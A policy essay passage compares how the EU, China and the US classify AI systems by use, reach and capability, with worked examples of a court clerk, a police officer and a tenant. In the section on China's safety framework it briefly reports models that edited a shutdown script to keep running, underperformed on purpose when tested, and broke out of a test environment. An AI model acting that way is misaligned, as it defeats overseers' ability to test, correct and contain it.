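*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators look at the whole chain of events that leads to harm in a particular use, not just at the AI system. For a face-recognition arrest, that would include the lineup and the warrant application. This makes a use-based law work better for the uses it lists, but someone still has to list them.

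Listing the covered uses takes time, and a task-based rule can't apply to a use nobody has thought of. Colorado's duties for developers generally apply only if they sold or marketed the tool for consequential decisions. Perault sees waiting as an advantage, because rules then follow evidence. That is reasonable for hiring software, since a legislature can learn from early mistakes and the people affected can still get another job. Waiting is much less reassuring when the risk is a cyberattack. Ball (2025), in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that use-based rules may miss the risks of the most advanced models.

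### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws but has not passed a general ban on them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from the bill.

In December 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of what was wrong with state law. Although an executive order can't repeal a state statute, it can add to the pressure on a legislature. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the administration's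 campaign among the reasons Colorado reconsidered its law.

State rules were still going ahead in late November 2026, when Zweifel-Keegan described 1 January as the real start of compliance in both Colorado and California. The executive order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state laws, with exceptions for areas such as a state government's own purchase and use of AI. Such a law would let Colorado regulate the police force's ranking program but not the supermarket's.

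## China: sorting by reach to the public, and a 2026 draft that adds task and capability

China's binding rules sort AI mainly by whether a service reaches the public. The heaviest duties fall on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning those that can influence what people think or bring them together to act. A program that ranks job applicants inside one organisation does neither, so a police force and a supermarket could both use it without filing anything with the internet regulator.

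The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security had already used the phrase in 2018, in rules on security assessments. They applied it to forums, microblogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and any other online service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could mobilise people for a particular activity. The CAC later extended this test from social media to algorithms and then to chatbots.

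### From news feeds to chatbots

The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover online services that use algorithms to generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results or dispatch workers. They apply to both news feeds and food-delivery apps. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and delivery platforms must protect couriers' pay and rest when they assign orders. But only providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the CAC.

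Under the same provisions, regulators are supposed to grade algorithms by factors including content type, number of users, importance of the data and how much the algorithm interferes with what users do. Chinese officials therefore had broader criteria in mind by 2022, but they based the filing duty on the opinion test alone. Two years later *Tiered Governance of Artificial Intelligence under the Risk-reduction Principle*, a Chinese law article, still found no concrete rules for graded regulation and recommended a dedicated AI law that would draw on the EU's.

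Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. This is the Chinese term for software that generates or alters text, images, voices or video. The rules require labels on realistic fakes and repeat the filing duty for services that could shape opinion. They also regulate by what a tool does, so a company that offers a tool for generating or editing faces or voices must carry out a security assessment, whatever its audience.

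The interim measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. The draft that the CAC published that April required a security assessment and a filing for every generative AI product offered to the public. The final text limits both duties to services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. A general chatbot easily meets that condition, since it answers questions on almost any subject for a large audience.

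### What the exclusion means for a court or police force

Article 2 limits the 2023 measures to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. It then excludes industry associations, companies, schools, research institutes, public cultural bodies and "relevant professional institutions" that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The list doesn't name courts or the police, but it ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", and a body that offers no such service to the public is outside the measures anyway.

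A court can therefore run a language model on its own servers to summarise case files, and a police force can use one to write reports, and neither has duties under these measures. But if the court puts a chatbot on its website to tell tenants about deadlines, it is offering a service to the public and the measures apply. The European Commission's draft guidelines do the opposite, placing a judge's research tool in the strict tier and the website chatbot outside it.

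It is less clear whether the measures cover a company that sells a model only to courts. Their definition of a provider includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface. The better reading is that a company selling only to courts is outside the measures too, as long as no member of the public can use the resulting service.

The exclusion makes sense if regulators are worried about the spread of information, because a tool that only a few judges can use won't spread rumours among the public. It makes less sense for ordinary mistakes, because reach is a stand-in for the number of uses, the first factor in the expected-harm formula, and ignores severity. In the earlier example of a court and the public using the same model, the Chinese rule covers the 10,000 uncorrected mistakes in answers to the public but not the two in court, however much damage those two do.

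General law fills part of the gap. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to state bodies as well as companies, and its Article 24 is a task-based rule. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The word "solely" limits the rule's use in court, because a judge who reads a summary and then signs the judgment has made the decision herself. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its annual turnover, while a state body that does so is ordered by a superior body or a regulator to correct the problem.

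### How a service gets its filing number

A company whose service meets the opinion test has to deal with two procedures. The algorithm filing dates from the 2022 provisions and works as follows:

1. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment report and a description for publication.
2. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to issue a filing number or refuse with reasons.
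3. The provider displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the published description.
4. It updates the filing within ten working days of a relevant change, and cancels it within 20 working days of closing the service.

The filing for generative AI is more demanding, because regulators expect it before launch. The provider first assesses its own training data and the model's answers, then gives the provincial office its assessment report, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and access to the model. Officials test the model themselves, and the CAC reviews the case before the service appears on the public list. In practice, this filing works much like a licence. A company that builds an app on a model already on the list only has to register the app with the provincial office and show users which model it uses.

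By the end of 2025, companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC, according to China Briefing, which is published by the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates. The regulator added another 48 services in March 2026, and total filings under the algorithm rules have passed 6,000. Firms that prepare the paperwork reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) per generative AI filing. That is a small expense for a large developer but might be a noticeable one for a small charity with a legal-advice chatbot.

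The testing shows that regulators worry most about violations of "core socialist values" and discrimination. In February 2024 the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body under the CAC, published a technical document that companies used for their self-assessments. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these risks concern "core socialist values", a category that runs from inciting subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Each of these needs at least 50 questions, while each of the others needs at least 20. When testers sample 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, which discourages developers from blocking everything that sounds political.

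Only two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unreliable answers, and they apply to sensitive services such as medical information. The neighbour with the eviction notice therefore uses a chatbot that has passed an official test, but the test barely checked whether it could correctly tell her if she must leave by Friday. The 2023 measures do require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, but they set no pass mark.

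A national standard on the same subject has followed. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the final text has much more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. It also questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

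### Judges answer for the result

The main rules on AI in Chinese courts come from the judiciary. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on the judicial use of AI, which are instructions to courts at every level rather than legislation for the public. The central rule is that AI may not replace a judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output can serve only as a reference, and judges bear responsibility for their rulings. Anyone using a court's AI tools may decline the help or stop at any time.

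The opinions encourage courts to use AI for a wide range of work. Judges can use it to find relevant statutes and similar cases, check evidence and draft documents, and court managers can use it to look for irregular rulings. The opinions apply one principle to all these uses, rather than sorting them into tiers as the EU's draft guidelines do, and call for ethical review, compliance checks and security assessments.

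Making judges responsible for the software's drafts gives them a reason to check the drafts but no extra time to do it. The Supreme People's Court reported that the average judge closed more than 350 cases in 2023, well over one per working day. At that pace, a judge may accept a draft that looks right, and the losing party may not learn that software wrote it. No outside regulator tests the tool or hears complaints about it, which leaves only a higher court.

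TC260 takes a similar approach to medicine. Its draft healthcare guide keeps physicians as the decision-makers, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). In October 2025 the CAC and the government's planning commission also issued guidance on large models in public administration, which treats them as assistants to officials. TC260's AI working group is preparing more detailed guides for six sectors. Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a news item on the group's July meeting, lists them as broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government affairs. The list has no separate guide for courts or police.

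### Face recognition and the police

The Ministry of Public Security doesn't appear to have published a general document on police use of AI comparable to the court opinions. The closest is a set of face recognition measures that it issued with the CAC in March 2025 and that took effect that June. They apply to anyone who uses the technology to process facial data in China, except for research and algorithm training, and contain no general exemption for the police.

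Their main rules require an organisation to have a specific purpose and a real need for collecting facial data, and to assess the effect on personal information beforehand. It can't make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. Cameras with face recognition in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs, and nobody may install them in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms. An organisation that stores facial data on 100,000 people must file with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days.

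Most of this restrains shops, landlords and employers more than the police. A gym generally needs members' separate consent to collect their facial data. Police can rely on their statutory duties instead, and a camera that serves public security meets the condition for public places almost by definition. The wrongful arrests in the United States began with a doubtful match that officers treated as an identification. The Chinese measures don't limit how many candidates a search may return or specify what other evidence an officer needs before an arrest, so those questions are left to criminal procedure law. The police ministry also co-wrote the measures and is one of the bodies that enforce them.

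### The July 2026 draft

A proposed national standard would sort AI applications differently. TC260's secretariat issued the text as a draft for comments on 15 July 2026 (Mok, 2026, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*). China Briefing describes a two-stage method for developers and operators.

They first classify the application in three ways:

- its setting, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services
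- its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
- its capability, meaning how capable and autonomous the system is.

They then grade it by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. An appendix lists risks under five headings: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative effects, and ethics. There are five levels, which China Briefing translates as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. Where the results differ, the strictest one applies:

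overall level = highest level among the application's risks

An application that is low-risk under four headings and major under the fifth is therefore major. This stops a company from hiding one serious danger behind several trivial ones, as it could if the method averaged the grades. But mistakes in grading push the result upwards. Suppose an application is low-risk under all five headings and an assessor has an independent 10% chance of overrating each one. The chance that at least one grade, and therefore the overall level, is too high is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

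The draft is closer to the ordinary meaning of risk than anything in the binding rules, because it explicitly includes likelihood and severity. It also applies to operators, and nothing in China Briefing's outline limits it to public services, so a court that runs its own summarising tool could grade the tool like any other application.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists setting, level of intelligence and scale of use as the three factors in TC260's September 2025 guidance. The July draft replaces scale with task, though the number of users can still affect severity if the assessor remembers to consider it. TC260 returned to setting, intelligence and scale when it updated the guidance this September, so its two current documents don't quite match.

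#### The four users under the draft

Suppose again that companies use one model to build separate products for the judge, the officer and the lawyer, and that the neighbour uses a public chatbot. The last column is a rough judgement based on likelihood and severity.

| User | Binding rules on generative AI | Setting and task under the draft | Probable grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge summarising a file and seeking precedents | Outside, though the court opinions apply | Court, decision support | The highest of the three products, because a mistake could cost someone a home |
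| Officer turning notes into a report | Outside | Policing, content generation | Low or middling, and higher if prosecutors rely on the report |
| Lawyer finding cases and drafting a brief | Outside if the firm runs the tool itself | Legal services, decision support | Below the judge's, because an opponent or the court may catch errors |
| Neighbour asking about Friday | Provider must file | General public, content generation | That of the chatbot's worst risk |

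Capability doesn't separate the first three, since they use the same model. It would matter if one product could act alone, for example by filing a court document without the lawyer's approval. The neighbour's result is the strangest, because her chatbot might get a high grade for being able to help someone write a phishing email or spread a rumour. Its provider would then take more precautions, but these needn't improve its answers on housing law.

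#### A recommendation with a doubtful deadline

The draft creates no duties yet, and the final version probably won't create any directly, because national standards of this type are normally recommended rather than mandatory. China Briefing says regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding law, and it expects state-owned companies to ask for conformity in tenders. If courts and police also asked for conformity when buying software, the standard could affect them through their contracts.

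The reported deadline for comments is 13 September 2027, but the year is most likely a mistake for 2026. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of technology rules, both give the 2027 date, and China Briefing takes the unusually long window as a sign that TC260 wants a lot of advice from industry. That window would last 425 days, whereas 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication, the usual minimum for a draft national standard in China. TC260 allows much less time for its practice guides. According to Digital Policy Alert, a consultation on how AI agents interact ran from 29 July to 12 August 2026, and the one on healthcare and education lasted about as long. If the year is wrong, comments closed almost three months ago and a final text could arrive well before late 2027.

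Companies may have to use another scale in the meantime. Song (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, reports on an industry standard for managing AI risks, which the industry ministry approved in July for use from 1 November. The standard has four levels based on impact. A small financial loss to an organisation is low-risk and a shutdown of its key business is severe, but neither example covers a person harmed by a decision.

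### Content control or a broader idea of harm

Observers disagree about what China's regulators are mainly trying to prevent. In a Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude that the binding rules have mainly aimed to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary concerns. The opinion test and the question bank fit this reading well, and so does the exclusion of internal tools, which would be odd if the aim were to protect defendants or patients.

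The alternative reading relies on TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance that the committee has revised every year since 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers three risks more fully than the first version did: misuse of AI to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, reduced demand for workers, and loss of human control over advanced systems. Its countermeasures include "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. In China Daily, a state-run newspaper, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". Sheehan and Singer also regard the change as significant, although they expect content control to remain the higher priority.

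TC260 went further in version 3.0, which it published on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that changed a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. Preventing the loss of control is one of the document's five principles. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), a commentary published this month in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, quotes President Xi Jinping's call to keep AI "safe and controllable".

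Both readings describe real documents, but those documents differ in legal force. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must currently pass a content test, but no binding rule requires it to pass a test for loss of control. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), accepts that version 3.0 isn't mandatory but expects regulators to treat it as a benchmark. The concerns also overlap. According to Sheehan and Singer, officials who fear that AI could escape human control also fear that it could escape the party's control.

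The broader idea of harm still barely covers the state's own use of AI. AGORA, a Georgetown database of AI policy documents, classifies *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* as applying mainly to the private sector. A court that relies too much on an AI summary can do serious harm without spreading banned content or losing control of the AI.

Guidance can become binding quickly in China. TC260 published a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and rules on labelling AI-generated content were in effect within a year of that framework. Sheehan and Singer expected version 2.0 to follow the same route. In July, TC260's working group discussed a standard on basic security requirements for AI agents. Unlike the grading method, this standard will be mandatory.

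## What happens when one general-purpose system serves every user

The EU's high-risk list, Colorado's list of consequential decisions and the task categories in China's draft standard all depend on knowing what a system is for. A general chatbot doesn't fit these schemes easily because its maker names no single use and its user chooses one with each request. A personnel manager could use the same chatbot to plan a dinner, translate an email and rank job applicants, but only the ranking would be a listed use.

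The difficulty is greatest in the EU, where a system's tier depends on the purpose its provider assigns before selling it. The AI Act can sort separate products for judges, lawyers and police officers fairly well, but it works much less well in the eviction dispute if the judge, the lawyer, the officer and the neighbour all use the same chatbot.

### How general-purpose AI got into the Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose AI. By the autumn of 2022, the Council had drafted rules that would have extended to it several of the duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance and technical documentation. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) objected that a developer can't guarantee that its model will work well in every product other companies build with it. A language model might search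 legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays, and designing it well for one of these jobs is little evidence that it will do another well. The position the Council adopted that December let a provider avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

ChatGPT had appeared a few days earlier, and the final negotiations were partly about how to treat the models behind such products. In a series of essays for Aspen Digital on how laws define general-purpose AI, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe three positions. The Parliament wanted public disclosures about all of these models, whatever their risk category. The Council preferred a code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back young European firms. The Commission proposed stricter obligations for the most capable models.

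The Act of 2024 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their products, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, the "systemic-risk" tier, have further duties. A chatbot's intended purpose, not the tier of the model it is built on, still determines whether it is a high-risk system.

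### Purpose, misuse and change of purpose

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes, whether in the manual or in an advertisement. The provider has to settle the purpose before putting the system on the market, and the European Commission adds that a system can be high-risk before anybody has used it.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. The high-risk rules require only providers of high-risk systems to allow for such misuse in their risk management, even if other providers can foresee the same misuse.

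The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page covers "Responsibilities along the AI value chain", the series of companies and users between a model's developer and the person it affects. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The rule explicitly includes general-purpose systems and applies to deployers as well as companies in the AI industry.

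The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider and give it the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The rule works well for a company that adds instructions about marking schemes to a general chatbot and sells it to schools as an exam marker. The company has given the system a new purpose and put that purpose in writing, so it is easy to say who is responsible. The rule is harder to apply to someone who just types a request.

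### The court clerk

Suppose that, after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, a clerk is preparing the eviction case for the judge. She pastes the file into a general chatbot on her office computer, asks it to summarise the facts, identify the legal issues and suggest precedents, and passes the answer on. The chatbot's maker has never mentioned courts in its materials.

The task is on the Act's list because the clerk is asking the chatbot to interpret the case, not just to search for documents. The result would be different if she had asked only for the names of the parties and witnesses so that she could send out summonses. The Commission regards that kind of extraction as clerical, and a tool for it would normally be outside the tier or exempt.

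The user is probably the right one too, because this clerk is helping a judge decide a case, not just managing the court.

The difficulty is that Article 3(12) lets the maker define the chatbot's purpose, and the maker hasn't named this use. On a literal reading, the chatbot is not high-risk when the clerk opens it. It can become high-risk only if she or the court has modified its purpose under Article 25(1)(c).

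The court is probably the deployer, since the clerk uses the chatbot for the court's work. Arguably, it has also become a provider. DLA Piper, a law firm, argues in its briefing *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that the user of a multi-purpose system determines its specific use and so defines its purpose "in the regulatory sense". The user may then have a provider's duties. On this view, the court would have had to assess the chatbot's conformity with the Act before the clerk used it.

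The argument against this is that the clerk did not change the software, the instructions or the advertisements, and the next customer gets an identical product. If a request could modify a system's purpose, almost every misuse in a listed area would also be a modification, leaving little for Article 3(13) to cover.

A sensible middle position would treat a court as a provider only if it has done something that providers do. A single improvised request looks like misuse, but a court that writes a standard prompt for summarising files and tells all its clerks to use it has given the chatbot a new purpose in writing. This reading is fair to courts, but it means that neither the maker nor the court has a provider's duties for the improvised request, even though a mistake in that summary could affect the judgment as much as a mistake by software made for judges.

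### The draft's rule on broadly applicable systems

The European Commission closes much of this gap in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines of May 2026. If a provider presents its system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

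The Commission looks at everything the provider has published, from contracts and usage policies to advertisements. Terms of service that exclude high-risk uses are not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Limits have to be clear, concrete and the same across all materials.

Under this rule, the answer in the clerk's case depends on what the maker has written:

| The maker's materials | Chatbot's tier under the draft | Who has a provider's duties for the clerk's use |
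|---|---|---|
| Offer help with any task and don't mention courts | High-risk | The maker |
| Exclude court use in the terms of service, but advertise case summaries to public bodies | High-risk | The maker |
| Exclude court use clearly and consistently | Not high-risk | Probably nobody for one improvised request, and probably the court if it makes this a standard practice |

Paragraph 12 seems to conflict with paragraph 77, in which the Commission equates "intended to be used" with the purpose that the provider defines. If that purpose doesn't include a listed use, the system can't be high-risk under the list. The paragraphs are compatible if paragraph 12 applies only when the provider hasn't excluded a use. A provider that offers a chatbot for everything has, in effect, included use in courts. This also explains why foreseeable misuse still doesn't in itself form part of the intended purpose,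 as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The clerk's request is an intended use if the provider has set no limits and a misuse if the provider has properly excluded it.

But "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" describes what the system can do rather than what its maker intends. This moves the test some way towards classifying by capability, which the Act otherwise does only for models.

#### Refusals and agents

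A maker can sometimes limit what its product does, as well as the uses its documents allow. In its guidance on elections, the Commission says that a general-purpose system with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that tells users it can't give voting advice, would not be high-risk under the elections entry. The chatbot could still explain how to register or where to vote.

This solution doesn't work for courts. A chatbot can recognise a request for voting advice from its words, but the entry on courts depends on who is asking, and a court clerk's request for case research looks the same as one from a lawyer or a law student. The maker would have to refuse case research requests from everyone, or ask users who they are and believe the answer.

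Agents carry out several steps with different tools, which raises the question of whether to assess the tools separately or together. Suppose the clerk's assistant extracts the facts with one company's tool, searches a case-law database with another's and drafts a note for the judge with a third's. Each tool might be exempt on its own, but paragraph 75 of the draft prohibits splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, so the Commission would probably assess all three as one system.

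The rule requires the parts to serve an intended high-risk purpose together, and it's unclear whose intention counts when the agent has picked the tools itself. Paragraph 75 also doesn't identify the provider of the combination. The provider could be the company that makes the agent or the court that installed it, or there could be no provider if the agent improvised the combination for a single use.

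### If every assistant is high-risk

If the Commission keeps paragraph 12 and applies it literally, almost every general assistant on the market could become high-risk. DLA Piper gives Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Harvey, an assistant for lawyers, as examples of multi-purpose tools. It notes that many providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. All of these areas overlap with the Act's list of high-risk uses.

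There are good arguments for giving developers these duties. They know how they trained the model and can change it, and one company can test it once so that thousands of courts and schools don't each have to. Lenhart and colleagues report that advocates of strong regulation make a similar point about developers' knowledge.

The difficulty with a general-purpose system is the amount of testing it needs. If an assistant can plausibly serve 15 of the 25 uses on the list, and its maker tests each one in the EU's 24 official languages, the maker would have to run 360 sets of tests and repeat many of them after a substantial change to the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses how often AI systems change.

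A court would learn less from tests of a general-purpose system than from tests of a product built for courts, because nobody knows in advance what a clerk will paste in or ask. A maker could tune a separate model for each use, but, as Lenhart and colleagues point out, those models would no longer be general-purpose.

The tier would also stop separating dangerous uses from harmless ones. Someone who wants a recipe would be using a high-risk system, and so would the neighbour asking about eviction. She might benefit if the extra testing made the chatbot more reliable in general, but the maker would have no specific duty to test answers to her question, because it isn't on the list.

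### If makers write exclusions

Most makers would probably prefer to exclude high-risk uses. A maker that stops advertising its system for recruitment and court work, and excludes those uses in every document, loses some customers but avoids a large compliance project. It can do this without changing the product, much as the US Energy Department took its office Copilot out of the high-impact tier by changing the label.

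The duty may then fall on people who can't carry it out. Lenhart and colleagues repeat Boine and Rolnick's example of a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students, and say it's unclear whether the teacher or the school becomes the provider. If the school does, it would need a quality management system, technical documentation, a plan for monitoring the system in use, and controls on training data it has never seen. Because the maker clearly excluded such uses, Article 25 doesn't oblige the maker to help.

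For a school in that position, the duties effectively ban the practice, even though no legislator voted for a ban. Careful schools would forbid it, teachers at other schools would carry on, and a regulator would find it hard to tell the two kinds of school apart.

The result could be better if makers limited the general assistant and also sold courts, schools and recruiters separate versions that meet the high-risk requirements. The clerk would then have a lawful tool, and the court would have the lighter duties of a deployer. The result would depend heavily on price and convenience, because the general chatbot is already on her computer. Makers have a reason to offer both, since under paragraph 12 advertising the general version to courts would bring it into the high-risk tier.

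### What industry and civil society asked for

The software industry's sharpest criticism is in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach*, which the trade group BSA published in September 2026. BSA argues that paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines turns the intended-purpose test into a "capability test", because no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. It wants the Commission to delete the passage about feasible and foreseeable uses.

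BSA overstates the requirement, because the Commission asks providers to describe limits clearly and consistently, not to make misuse impossible. But BSA is right that the disputed passage brings capability into the test. If the Commission deleted that passage, the rest of the paragraph could still cover a maker that advertises its assistant for everything.

BSA also objects to paragraph 75 because it fears that the developer of a harmless component could acquire high-risk duties when another company builds it into a high-risk tool. Article 25 already gives the responsibility to whoever makes that change, and BSA wants the guidelines to follow it. Paragraph 75 doesn't necessarily have the effect BSA fears, since it sets the tier of the combined system and doesn't make every supplier a provider. A sentence clarifying this in the final text would help.

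In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, accepts the requirement of clear and consistent limits. It asks the Commission to confirm that a product with a properly limited purpose doesn't become high-risk just because the model inside it could do more. ACT also wants examples of when a deployer becomes a provider, and an assurance that ordinary configuration or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) won't unexpectedly turn a deployer into a provider.

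According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the digital-rights group CDT Europe notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk when someone deploys them, even if the original provider never intended it. The group wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer who changes a model's purpose takes on a provider's responsibilities. It also criticises examples in the draft that seem to let human oversight take a system out of the high-risk tier, since people may rely too heavily on the AI's output. The clerk's judge may do so because there are many cases to get through and the summary reads well.

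ACT and CDT Europe would probably disagree about which changes should make someone a provider, but both want a clear rule. The Commission hasn't given one, but in the draft it promises separate guidelines on Article 25 with more detail on each kind of change. CERRE reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing them, and they don't seem to have appeared by early December.

The classification guidelines are also still a draft. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a German law firm's guide, notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects the final version before the duties start in December 2027. A company planning a product for that date does not yet know whether the final version will keep paragraph 12.

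### GPT-4o and the ban on reading emotions

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition depends on where AI is used, even if the system is general-purpose. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Two months later, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could talk with users in real time. According to Hyperdimensional, the model guessed a researcher's mood through his phone's camera during the live demonstration. The ban has applied since February 2025.

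The same ability therefore has a different legal status depending on who uses it and for what. A manager may not use it to find out whether an employee is bored in a meeting. A shop that measures its customers' moods with a product made for the purpose would be using a high-risk system, because emotion recognition is on the high-risk list under biometrics. A person who tries it on her own face at home has no duties.

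Hyperdimensional asked at the time whether ChatGPT had become unlawful in European schools. It seems it had not. The ban covers selling or using AI for this purpose, so a teacher breaks it by pointing the camera at a pupil but not by planning lessons with the same app. The clerk's case is harder because the high-risk tier depends on the maker's intent, while this ban also applies directly to what the user does.

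A user can also obey the ban without technical documents or access to the model. A teacher complies by not asking the question. That makes bans easier to apply to users of a general chatbot than duties to test and document the system. But hardly anyone will notice if a teacher breaks the rule on his own phone.

The essay argues that a person may lawfully judge someone's mood from their face, so there's no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT to do it. It favors laws about conduct that apply whatever technology someone uses. But a teacher can watch only a few faces at a time and soon forgets most of what he sees, whereas software can score every pupil all day and keep the results. That difference seems to justify a special rule for schools, though the case for a ban is weaker when someone asks a single question about one photograph.

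### Engler's proposal to move the model with the duties

In 2022, Engler proposed that a developer that wanted to sell a general-purpose model for hiring, medicine, education, finance or another high-risk use should have to hand over the model itself, with documentation on its data and training. The company that built the final product would then have what it needed to meet its duties and could bear full responsibility for the product, so regulators would have only one company to deal with. Because the rule would cover any pre-trained model, lawmakers wouldn't need to define general-purpose AI.

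He argued that access through an API, which lets one company's software use another's model, isn't enough for thorough testing. A company that has the model can probe it however it likes, remove parts of it or alter it. A company that rents access can do much less, and it pays for every test because developers charge by the amount of data.

The Act adopted only part of this idea. Article 25 can move a provider's duties to another party, and model developers must give information to companies that build on their models. But developers don't have to hand over the model itself, so a company that makes a tool for judges may be responsible for a system it can examine only from the outside.

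Engler's rule would help that company but do little for the clerk, because a court that uses a model through a website hasn't bought it and probably employs nobody who could test it. Developers would also resist the rule. Engler expected them to prefer charging for access and keeping control of their intellectual property.

Copies of a model can help people produce fake pornography, harassment and disinformation, and he acknowledged that his proposal would probably make such harms "mildly worse". He didn't think rules for the model could prevent them, and looked instead to moderation of online platforms and to laws like the EU's Digital Services Act.

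## Sorting by capability: compute thresholds and developer size

Engler's rule would apply when a company turned a model into a product for hiring, medicine or another high-risk use. But some hazards exist before anyone builds a product. If a model can give expert help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, anyone with access to it can get that help, whether they work for a court, a hospital or a criminal gang. Supporters of capability-based classification therefore want duties that start with the developer, before anyone knows who the users will be.

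### A hazard that comes with the model

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which the American AI company published in July, shows the kind of ability that supporters of sorting by capability have in mind. Working with one researcher, the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update really comes from its stated sender. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system that an international team designed to withstand future quantum computers.

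The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. The report also describes a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Cryptography Engineering's blog post *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) cautions that the two results differ a lot in quality. Neither result affects any system in use.

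Thieves using the same model for the same task could have forged payment orders if they had found a similar flaw in a scheme that banks rely on. A rule for public authorities wouldn't cover them, and they wouldn't file impact assessments anyway. A task-based rule would have to cover looking for weaknesses in ciphers, which is also the ordinary work of honest cryptographers. The developer can test for the ability in advance and decide who gets access. Anthropic had that choice in July because it hadn't yet released the model.

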